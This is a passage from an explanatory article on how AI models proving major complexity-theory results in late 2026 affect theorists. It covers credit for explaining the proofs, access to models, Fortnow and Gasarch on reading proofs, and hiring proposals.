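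Aaronson's own concern was who gets to explain the results. OpenAI's release of raw proofs set off a race to understand them, and that work may bring little credit. Anthropic's arrangement with Alman and Williams avoided the race, but it let a private company choose which mathematicians would explain its model's work. Aaronson was unsure which approach was better. For VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic instead posted Claude's paper directly, so both companies left the explaining to whoever wanted to do it.

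The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, said that its advice to OpenAI was not an endorsement of how the company had obtained its results. It also argued that mathematical research cannot consist only of understanding what AI labs produce. Mathematicians need to pursue their own questions, which requires fair access to powerful models and enough computing power. The November releases make this more pressing, because both companies used models that were not available to the public.

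After the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Anthropic stayed silent while rumors spread over the Thanksgiving weekend that it could break the encryption that protects the internet. The algorithm it later announced attacks a system that is not widely used, and would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that Anthropic had "irresponsibly let a rumor mill run amok".

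### What theorists do now

In March 2026, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* that a proof gives an understanding of why a theorem is true. By November he could not get excited about reading the new proofs. In a dialogue with Gasarch that he posted on the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, he says that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving other theorems, and that they can now give ChatGPT an old proof and ask it to prove a related result. Gasarch answers that he reads proofs for his own enlightenment, as he would read a history book.

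Fortnow already works this way to some extent. In September 2026 he noticed that a new paper could answer a question he had wondered about in the 1990s. Working out the details would have taken him a long time, so he had Claude do it. In 2022 he had written that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and he admits he failed to imagine that it would find proofs itself within five years.

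In October, Gasarch raised a risk of working this way. If AI exhausts what known techniques can prove, people will need new ideas, but by then they may have lost the habit of finding them. Reading proofs closely is one way to keep that habit. Fortnow and Gasarch agree that people should still be able to prove simple things, and Fortnow adds "maybe a few tougher things as well".

Aaronson felt satisfaction that his conjecture was true and awe that a machine had proved it, but also disappointment, because he thinks people would very likely have proved it with some more years. He was also tired of the stream of results and no longer considered himself an expert on the conjecture. According to 张, Ben Livshits of Imperial College London told *New Scientist* that AI can now do research-level mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that its long-term effects on science deserve careful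 thought.

Universities have to decide sooner how to judge young researchers. Having more papers no longer indicates more ability, and Fortnow expects people to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once hiring depends on them. On the Computational Complexity blog, he shares a proposal from a group of theory faculty that departments consider at most three papers a candidate has written since July 2026 and test thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for example with a blackboard talk.
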